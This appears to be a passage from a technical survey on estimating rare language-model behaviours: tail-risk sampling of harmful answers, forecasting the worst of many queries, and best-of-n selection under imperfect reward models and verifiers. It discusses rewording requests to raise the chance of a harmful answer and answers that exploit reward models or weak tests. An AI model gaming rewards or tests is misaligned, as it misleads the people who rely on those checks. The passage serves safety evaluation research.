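In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer when sampled repeatedly on the same prompt. They tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 random draws per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

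To avoid drawing 10,000 answers each time, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. This matched the plain-sampling estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But they checked their estimates against 10,000 plain draws per request, and by the 3/n rule those draws can't confirm any estimate far below 1 in 10,000.

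The estimates apply only to the exact wording of the request, no matter how many samples they are based on. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from less than one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording.

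Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, down to one in a billion, in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. They adjusted the weights of a copy of the model, using a training objective that rewards signs that the event is getting closer and penalises the copy for drifting too far from the original. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, this doesn't need any examples of the event to begin with, but someone has to supply a signal that shows when the event is getting closer.

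Most of the test events were simple, such as a given token appearing somewhere in the next 50. Researchers can work out p for such events without ever seeing one, because the model assigns a probability to the token at every step, whether or not the sampling program picks it. The sum of those probabilities up to the token's first appearance averages exactly p across samples. For events with p between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the trained copy needed about 1,100 draws to get within a factor of ten of p in 95% of runs, while plain sampling needed about 92 million.

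Training the copy takes a lot of compute, so the method is worthwhile only when the event is rare enough. The table gives results at the same level of accuracy for events in which three particular words appear in a given order within ten tokens of GPT-2 text.

| Probability of the event | Plain draws needed | Draws needed from the trained copy | Saving in draws | Saving in computing time, including training |
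|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 12× | 0.02× |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 113× | 0.4× |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 388× | 1.4× |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020× | 7.6× |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |

The number of plain draws is about 3/p in every row, because a run in which the event never occurs counts as a failure. When the three words could appear in any order, the largest reduction in computing time was only 11-fold. That event can happen in more ways, and the copy has to learn them all.

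Importance sampling can also mislead in this way. Suppose a behaviour can arise in two equally likely ways and the altered copy has learned only one of them. Nearly every run will then give an estimate of half the true p, and the estimates will vary too little to reveal the error. The estimate is still right on average if the copy gives the missing route some tiny probability, but only because of an enormous weight on a draw that the tester will almost never see. Yang and colleagues monitor the spread of the weights during training, but they concede that this can't reveal routes that never appear in the sample.

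*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to text. The method pauses a batch of half-written answers at regular points and groups them by how promising they look. It copies answers in groups that have few, drops some from crowded groups, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. All the text comes from the original model, and the estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen.

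The method's efficiency depends on the grouping. On a story prompt that a small model continued with toxic text about once in 80,000 samples, the best grouping used the model's internal activations early on and a toxicity classifier later, and was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Using the classifier throughout was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, because a story's ending is hard to predict from its opening words. Random grouping was even less efficient.

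A doubling is small compared with Yang and colleagues' savings, but the samples from splitting are easier to reuse. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues loosened the definition of toxic text after sampling, which made the event six to seven times as common. Most of the splitting estimates for the new definition were off by about 2%. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method, which had concentrated on the original event, was 58% too low.

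### Forecasting the worst query

A developer can't tell from estimates for single prompts how bad the worst of the next 100,000 queries will be. Jones and colleagues therefore measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test set and extrapolate from the highest values. The danger here comes from the queries with the highest p, unlike the power law of pass@k, which comes from the problems with the lowest p.

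They turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let ψₙ be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions these scores settle onto a straight line when n is large:

ln(1/n) = a·ψₙ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest-scoring test queries and extend the line, so −log p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. Between these two points, −log p shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by a third again at each further step, to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and about 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have a p of about 1.7%, even though no query in the test came close to that.

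A test of the method on requests for dangerous information used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, some of the others must have been off by far more than the average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

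For most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed text, which can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities. A smaller test estimated p by sampling answers and counting those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but Jones and colleagues left out any substance for which at least one of the first 100 queries already had a p of 0.5 or more. Importance sampling could reduce the compute such tests need, and Angell and colleagues have since used it to predict the worst case among reworded requests.

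The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which will be false if users change their wording until something works. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the tail, which will be false if a few queries trigger the behaviour by a different mechanism from all the others. If one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including such a query, and a line fitted to a test without one can't account for the phrase's effect.

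## Best-of-n selection with an imperfect reward model

Knowing how often a model produces a rare answer doesn't help a user pick that answer out of a large batch. No equivalent of the proof checker Lean exists for essays, advice or chat replies, so users rely on a reward model to pick an answer, and the one it scores highest may not be the best.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption about such choices, an answer with score r₁ beats an answer with score r₂ with probability

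1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Training fits the reward model's scores to the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Best-of-n then selects by these scores, not by the true reward.

### How far selection moves from the prior

Best-of-n changes which answers reach the user, and the size of this change has a simple upper bound. Give every answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the prior's answers that score lower. The rank of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks has the density

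n·u^(n−1)

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by nu^(n−1), where u is the fraction of the model's answers that the reward model scores lower. This factor is at most n, which it reaches only at the very top of the ranking. With n = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely, while an answer at the median is almost never selected.

The KL divergence from the prior is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns. The average of log u for the highest of n ranks is −1/n, so the divergence comes to

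log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 3.6 nats for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 8.2 for n = 10,000, so each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this expression is an upper bound on the KL divergence. Several earlier papers had treated it as exact. The counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that the n draws almost never contain a repeat, which is common for long texts.

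### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) first systematically measured how true reward changes as selection gets stronger. Because human judgements are expensive, the study used a fixed "gold" reward model instead and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. As the answers' KL divergence from the original model grew, the gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, then fell. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies needed more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Larger language models gained less from selection, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller models.

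The same pattern appears when the true reward is whether an answer is correct. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, tested three language models on GSM8K and used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project (OASST) to choose among up to 512 answers. As n increased, accuracy peaked and then fell, but the score of the chosen answer kept rising, so the decline could not be detected from the score alone.

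More preference data postpones the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analysed a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M comparisons bear on the prompt and selection may move at most K nats from the prior, the average gain in true reward is at most

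σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2M)})

The K part limits how strongly the method can select, given the information allowed by the M part, where M is the number of relevant comparisons. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the largest useful n grows roughly in proportion to M. Doubling the gain requires about four times the log n, which means raising M to roughly the fourth power. If 1,000 relevant comparisons support a certain gain, twice that gain would require about a trillion.

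Assuming independent rewards is pessimistic because a comparison between two answers then provides no information about a third, whereas real reward models generalise. The square-root-of-log-M form still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in Aouad and colleagues' experiments. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons.

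### Why there is a best number of draws

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned over-optimisation into theorems. They measure a method by its *regret*, the expected true reward of a good target policy minus the expected true reward of the method. They measure the reward model by its mean squared error on answers drawn from the prior:

ε² = average of (score − true reward)²

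The third quantity is a coverage coefficient C. Huang and colleagues average the ratio between target and prior over the target's answers, instead of taking its maximum, but for a single behaviour of probability p both versions equal 1/p. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the regret of best-of-n is at most about

C/n + √(n·ε²)

The first term is the risk that the batch contains nothing as good as the target's answers, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term comes from the reward model's mistakes. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on the answers it returns is at most n times ε², the mean squared error on ordinary answers. The average error on the returned answers is therefore at most the square root of n·ε².

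Because one term falls and the other rises, their sum has a minimum. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

−C/n² + ε/(2√n) = 0, so n = (2C/ε)^(2/3)

For a one-in-10,000 answer and an ε of 0.001, the minimum is at about 74,000 draws:

| Draws (n) | C/n | √(n·ε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 30,000 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 74,000 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
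| 200,000 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Huang and colleagues give a tighter bound for a single behaviour, with e^(−n/C) in place of C/n. The sum then reaches its minimum of about 0.22 at roughly 36,000 draws. The regret of best-of-n can itself rise at large n, since they also construct cases in which it grows as √(n·ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

In practice nobody knows C or ε for a given prompt, so a user can't use the formula to decide when to stop increasing n. Schweisthal and colleagues instead choose n from records of past answers, each with its observed true reward. They weight each answer by how much more likely best-of-n is to produce it than a single draw. When answers don't repeat, this weight is n·u^(n−1), and they can estimate u by drawing more answers and comparing scores. The weighted average, with a correction that reduces noise, estimates the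 true reward for each n. Their cautious rule picks the n with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw, and uses a single draw if no bound is above zero.

This works best for modest n. For n = 10,000, almost all the weight falls on the top few answers in every 10,000, so the records would have to contain tens of thousands of answers with known true rewards. The rule also sets one n for all prompts, although the best n may differ greatly between easy and hard questions.

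### A floor under every selection method

A cleverer method than best-of-n can't avoid the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues consider all methods that may draw answers from the prior and see each answer's score and prior probability. For any such method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the prior allows, there is some combination of true reward and reward model with error at most ε for which the regret is at least

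¼ · √(C·ε²)

This expression doesn't depend on the number of draws, so more sampling can't lower the floor. With C = 1/p and ε = 0.01, the floor on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.025 for a behaviour with probability 1/100, 0.08 for 1/1,000 and 0.25 for 1/10,000.

A simple case shows why such a small error can cause so much regret. Suppose a model has 10,000 equally likely answers, only one of which is right, and the reward model gives all of them a score of zero. The reward model is wrong about one answer in 10,000, by a full point, so ε² is 1/10,000 and ε is 0.01. However many times the search draws the right answer, its score is the same as that of the other 9,999. The regret is nearly 1, well above the general floor of 0.25.

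Finding rarer answers therefore takes a better reward model as well as more draws. If an answer is ten times rarer, the reward model's mean squared error must be ten times smaller to keep the same floor. A developer would also find it hard to confirm that the reward model is good enough. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 30,000 answers with known true rewards to have a 95% chance of including even one from a blind spot that covers 1 in 10,000 answers.

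The floor is a worst case, and a real reward model may make its mistakes where they do no harm. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, also object to ε. Doubling all the scores changes ε but not the answer that best-of-n returns, because only the order of the scores matters. They instead measure how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better. They judge a method by its win rate, the chance that its answer beats a fresh draw from the prior. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, though it still deteriorates when n is too large.

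This result is reassuring for chatbots, but less so for a search for rare, excellent answers. If quality is a matter of degree, an answer at the 99th percentile already wins 99% of comparisons, so even the best answer in 10,000 can raise the win rate by only one percentage point. Pairwise disagreement, like ε, is also insensitive to rare answers, because an answer with a probability of 1/10,000 appears in only about two of every 10,000 random pairs.

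### Why errors collect in the tail

A reward model is trained mostly on typical answers. An error on a behaviour with probability p contributes to ε² only in proportion to p, so training does little to correct it when p is small, and ordinary tests rarely reveal it. Best-of-n then selects the highest-scoring answer from a large batch, and that answer may be unusually good or unusually overrated.

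Whether drawing more answers helps depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. The top-scoring answer of 1,000 is then on average 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical answer, compared with 3.2 if the scores were perfect. With 10,000 draws it is 2.7 standard deviations better, so errors of this kind increase the number of draws needed to reach a given quality, but extra draws never do harm. If very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the top-scoring answer in a huge batch nearly always has a huge error, and the average quality of the winners falls back to that of a single draw.

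Accuracy can drop below that of a single draw, as some experiments below show. When this happens, the features that earn the highest scores are more common in wrong answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example with the OASST reward model and a word problem about laundry. Among 1,000 answers, the reward model gave the top score to a long, neatly numbered solution that mixed up two people's laundry and reached 50 pounds instead of 100. For a different problem, it ranked a short, correct solution 976th out of 1,000.

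Some reward models don't fail this way. On one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues compared the scores that four reward models gave to right and wrong answers. The best of them, ARMO-RM, scored at least one right answer above every wrong one, so best-of-n with a large enough n would always choose a right answer.

### Selecting more cautiously

Pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning, means treating an uncertain estimate as if it were probably too high. Huang and colleagues' method, *inference-time pessimism*, applies it by limiting how much more likely selection can make any answer. It aims for the distribution q over answers that maximises

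expected score under q − β · χ²(q, prior)

Here χ² is half the average, under the prior, of (q/prior − 1)². Because of the square, making one answer 100 times as likely costs far more than making it ten times as likely. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies the prior probability of each answer by

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where λ is the threshold that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Answers scoring below λ are dropped, and above it the multiplier rises in a straight line with the score.

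To approximate this distribution, the program draws n answers and finds the λ at which their average multiplier is 1. It then uses rejection sampling, going through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returning the first one it accepts. For scores between 0 and 1, the multiplier can't go much above 1/β. Extra draws bring the result closer to the intended distribution without raising this limit. In best-of-n, the corresponding limit is n, so it rises with every extra draw.

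With β = ε/√C and enough draws, the regret is at most a constant times √(C·ε²), which matches the floor up to a constant. Best-of-n can't always do this. Huang and colleagues construct cases with a small C in which no choice of n gets its regret below roughly ε^(2/3). In these cases, the target makes a few answers enormously more likely than the prior does. But for a single behaviour of probability p, well-tuned best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rate.

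Their experiments compared the two methods with up to 8,192 answers per problem. The table gives the percentage change in Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, relative to its accuracy with a single answer.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
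| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

Pessimism prevented the damage from the worst reward model but lost some of the gain from ARMO-RM. The difference of about ten points on GSM8K is well outside the margin of error, while the difference on MATH is not. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β they found for pessimism but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n did about as well.

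Sriraman and Block propose a simpler safeguard. Their method draws n answers and returns a random one from the top n/M, for a fixed M. With M = 100 and n = 10,000, it picks at random from the top 100. However large n gets, no answer can become much more than M times as likely as it was before selection. They prove that this rule can achieve the best possible win rate up to constant factors, and they construct cases in which inference-time pessimism has a far worse win rate.

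Yu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, argue that inference-time pessimism is too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their own method, *caution*, estimates the uncertainty of each score separately. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. On an unfamiliar kind of answer the predictor does badly, and the method uses the size of its error as a penalty:

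cautious score = score − λ · (prediction error)²

In this formula, λ is the strength of the penalty. The program then returns the answer with the highest cautious score. The predictor needs example answers but no labels, and calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as calculating the score.

Yu and colleagues tested it on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with OASST as the reward model and n up to 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems and used the other two datasets to test whether it still worked on unfamiliar questions. The first figure in each cell is the highest accuracy at any n, and the second is the accuracy at n = 512.

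| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Cautious score | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 512 was almost never right. Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best there and on MATH-500, so using the reward model made selection worse. Part of the penalty's success may come from formatting. The penalty moved the laundry solution from first to 996th, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the solution looked unfamiliar partly because it didn't give the final number in the format the prompt asked for.

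A larger predictor network reproduced the reward model's activations more accurately but selected worse answers, because it was also accurate on unusual answers and so failed to flag them. Replacing the reward model's activations with those of a random network removed most of the benefit.

### The cost when the rare answer is good

Suppose a reward model correctly gives a one-in-10,000 answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0. Best-of-n with 30,000 draws returns that answer 95% of the time. Inference-time pessimism with β = 0.01 returns it about 1% of the time, however many draws it uses, because it can make the answer only about 100 times as likely as in a single draw. Picking at random from the top hundredth of the batch has the same limit. With either method, 30,000 draws give about the same chance of success as 100.

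Lowering β to 1/10,000 solves this problem, but it lets through an overrated bad answer of the same rarity just as easily, because the cap depends on an answer's probability and score, not on whether the score is right. For a one-in-10,000 answer and an ε of 0.01, the theory also recommends a β of 1/10,000. The upper bound on regret is then about 1, ignoring constants, so it guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

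In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) try to set the level of caution for each prompt from the distribution of scores near the maximum. When many answers score close to the top (a heavy tail, in their terms), their analysis favours pessimism, because aggressive selection gains little and is more likely to pick an answer that the reward model has overrated. When high scores are very rare (a light tail), it favours aggressive selection, because a mild preference for higher scores will rarely select the few exceptional answers.

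Aggressive selection can favour high-scoring answers far more strongly than gentle selection. In a softened version of best-of-n, an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score, so at a temperature of 0.05, an answer scoring 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one scoring 0.5. In the pessimistic rule that Hsu and colleagues analyse, weight is proportional to score, so the ratio is only 2. Their rule omits the threshold λ that Huang and colleagues use to drop low-scoring answers, so the analysis makes pessimism look weaker than it has to be.

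The adaptive method estimates the shape of the score distribution's tail from the highest scores in the batch, then uses that estimate to set the level of caution. In tests with up to 1,024 answers on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, plain best-of-n eventually got worse and inference-time pessimism stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher true rewards than pessimism and did not decline.

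However, the shape of the tail depends on the scores, not the true rewards. A one-in-10,000 shortcut that gets full marks produces the same light tail as an equally rare solution that deserves them, so the method would select aggressively in both cases. A batch of 1,024 answers would also miss either one about nine times out of ten, so the estimate would usually be based on other answers.

The kind of caution Yu and colleagues propose has a different drawback. It has no fixed cap, but it lowers the score of anything unfamiliar to the reward model, which may include a correct solution based on an unusual idea. On GSM8K, where the model often gets the answer right, familiarity is a reasonable guide to correctness. On a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 tries, nearly all the familiar answers are wrong. None of these experiments tested selection on problems that hard.

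An imperfect reward model can still help find rare good answers if someone can check a few answers properly. For example, an expert could check the 100 highest-scoring answers out of 30,000 draws. The rare good answer would then only have to rank in the top 100. A few overrated answers above it would take some of the expert's time, but the expert could still find it.

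## Pass-or-fail checks that accept wrong answers

Some verifiers can only accept or reject an answer. A test suite passes or fails a program, and a language model acting as a judge can answer yes or no. The natural way to search with such a verifier is to keep sampling answers until it accepts one. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, the accuracy of this search has a limit, however many samples are drawn.

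### Where the ceiling comes from

Suppose the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. A draw from a model that is right with probability p can then end in three ways:

- accepted and right, with probability a = τp
- accepted and wrong, with probability b = f(1 − p)
- rejected, with probability 1 − a − b

After a rejection the search is back where it started, because the next draw is independent. Rejections use up the budget but don't change the odds between the two kinds of accepted answer. A search with no limit on draws therefore returns a right answer with probability

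a / (a + b)

which is the share of accepted answers that are right. With a limit of N draws, the probability is

a / (a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^N)

where the second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that this formula also holds for a search that draws all N answers first and then picks one of the accepted ones at random.

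Suppose a model writes a correct program once in 10,000 tries and a wrong program that passes the tests once in 1,000 tries. If the tests accept every correct program, then a is 1/10,000, b is 1/1,000, and the ceiling is 1/11, or about 9%.

| Limit on draws | At least one draw is correct | Search returns a right program | Search returns a wrong program | Search returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
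| 100 | 1% | 0.9% | 9.5% | 89.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.1% | 60.7% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0.002% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 9.1% | 90.9% | practically 0% |

Increasing the draws from 1,000 to 10,000 adds three percentage points of right answers and thirty of wrong ones. To raise the ceiling to 90%, the tests would have to accept at most about one wrong program in 90,000. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need to run about 270,000 wrong programs through the tests and see none accepted to confirm that rate.

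Even these weak tests would cut an expert's reading from about 10,000 programs for each correct one to about 11.

### Measuring the ceiling on programming tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on two similar sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as right only if it also passed the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests. They collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest was GPT-4o.

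The weaker a model was on a single try, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For many of the weaker models, even the accepted programs were right less often than a single try by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling would let those models match it.

A typical wrong program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

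Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many tries are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave each right program a value of 1, each wrong one a penalty between 0 and 8, and a search that returned nothing a value of 0, and they treated computing as free. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At higher penalties it could be zero, meaning the model was better left unused. The results varied by model, and for the Code Llama and Command families the best limit was much higher when the penalty was low.

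Later tries are less likely to be right, even though each draw is independent, because a run of rejections is evidence that the task is hard. The table comes from a simplified model with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy (87% of tries are right), 42% are hard (13% of tries are right), and the tests accept a quarter of all wrong programs. Each row assumes that the tests rejected all earlier tries.

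| Try | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| 3 | 15% | 21% | 58% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the third try does more harm than good on average, so the search should stop after two. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, even the first try isn't worth making.

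This advice to stop early applies when working through tasks of unknown difficulty. When p and f are known for a single task, every try has the same expected value, so the best choice is either to continue until the verifier accepts something or never to start. In the one-in-10,000 example, sampling is worthwhile only if a wrong program does less than a tenth as much harm as a right one does good. If wrong answers do no harm, extra draws never reduce the chance of returning a right one. By contrast, best-of-n with a flawed reward model can become less accurate as n grows.

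### Do stronger models fool the tests more or less often?

Iyengar's October 2026 paper seems to contradict this finding about weaker models, because it reports that wrong programs from stronger models pass fixed tests more often. Iyengar reanalysed public data, including the HumanEval and MBPP samples from Stroebl and colleagues. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The rank correlation between a model's single-try accuracy and the share of its wrong programs accepted was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. The public tests for CodeContests gave the same ordering.

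The two results are compatible because "false positive rate" means something different in each. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, b/(a + b), while Iyengar uses it for f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Iyengar presents the rise in f as a replication of the earlier finding, but Stroebl and colleagues found that their rate falls as models improve.

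A stronger model's wrong programs can pass more often even though fewer of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right on 10% of tries and a strong one on 90%, and their wrong programs pass at the rates (f) measured for Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o, then about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because its odds of being right are 81 times as high, which outweighs its wrong programs being 21 times as likely to pass.

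*Mining or Synthesis?*, a 2026 paper on mathematical reasoning, covers the simpler case in which f stays fixed. It uses Bayes' theorem to show that the share of accepted answers that are wrong then rises as the model's ability falls. The same reasoning applies to a single strong model as problems get harder. As p approaches zero, nearly every answer an imperfect verifier accepts is wrong, however capable the model is on other problems.

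Language models acting as judges also catch far fewer errors when the answers come from stronger models. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Variation in Verification*, where 15 models judged each other's answers on 12 benchmarks. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the accuracy gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 shrank by 75.7%. So a weaker model can nearly catch up with a stronger one if its mistakes are easy to spot, though these two models were fairly similar.

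Zhou and colleagues also found that judges recognised correct answers less often on harder problems. This makes rare successes even harder to find, because τ falls along with p and the judge may reject the one correct answer the search produced.

### Asking several judges

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and go with the majority. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Let T₁ and F₁ be the chances that one judgement accepts a right or a wrong answer, and T_k and F_k the chances that a majority of k judgements does. Iyengar shows that the extra judgements lower the ceiling exactly when

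F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

In other words, they do harm when voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers are plausible enough to fool a judge three times in four, while the rest fool a judge one time in twenty. A single judgement accepts 47% of wrong answers. The majority verdict of very many judgements accepts all the plausible ones, which are 60% of wrong answers. If the judges always accept the same 90% of right answers and the model is right on 40% of tries, the ceiling falls from 56% with a single judgement to 50% with the majority verdict.

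Real judges showed a mild version of this on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Using nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at the average rate, only about 15% would have been accepted by that many.

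Success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the practical harm was tiny. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine judgements improved success by 1.2 points with four answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64. These results are stronger evidence that extra judges can waste money than that they do serious damage.

Judges like those on MATH-500 would help little when right answers are rare. A judge that accepts half of all wrong answers raises the share of right answers from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 in 5,400 among the answers it accepts.

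### Weighting the verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* describes a more careful way to combine opinions, called Weaver. It uses 33 judges and reward models, discards the worst, turns the remaining scores into accept-or-reject votes, and gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers. The difficulty is measuring their accuracy without knowing which answers are right. Weaver infers it from how often pairs of verifiers agree. If S_i and S_j are the votes of two verifiers and Y records whether the answer is right, the method assumes that

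P(S_i, S_j) = Σ over Y of P(S_i | Y) × P(S_j | Y) × P(Y)

The left side comes from counting votes, and a small labelled sample supplies P(Y), the share of answers that are right. With enough pairs of verifiers, a program can solve for each verifier's accuracy, then use Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability that an answer is right.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* reports an average success rate of 87.7% on four benchmarks when selecting from 100 Llama 3.3 70B answers per question. Taking the first answer gave 68.4%, majority voting gave 72.2%, and selecting by an unweighted average of ten leading reward models gave 69.1%. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 91.9%.

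The method assumes that verifiers err independently of one another, given whether an answer is right or wrong, and this assumption matters most for rare answers. If five such verifiers each accepted every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, requiring all five to agree would let through only one wrong answer in 100,000. In the one-in-10,000 example, that would raise the ceiling to 91%. Verifiers that tend to accept the same wrong answers can't achieve this, and the paper reports diminishing gains from adding verifiers because their errors overlapped on hard examples. Weaver also had trouble on a harder set of competition problems, AIMO 2024, where few of the sampled answers were right.

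In Iyengar's reanalysis of the released data, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% on MATH-500, well above what the judges achieved. On GPQA it gave only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judgement. The Weaver paper reports 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, but that result is on a smaller selection of the questions, with answers from a newer Llama model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

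### Writing more tests

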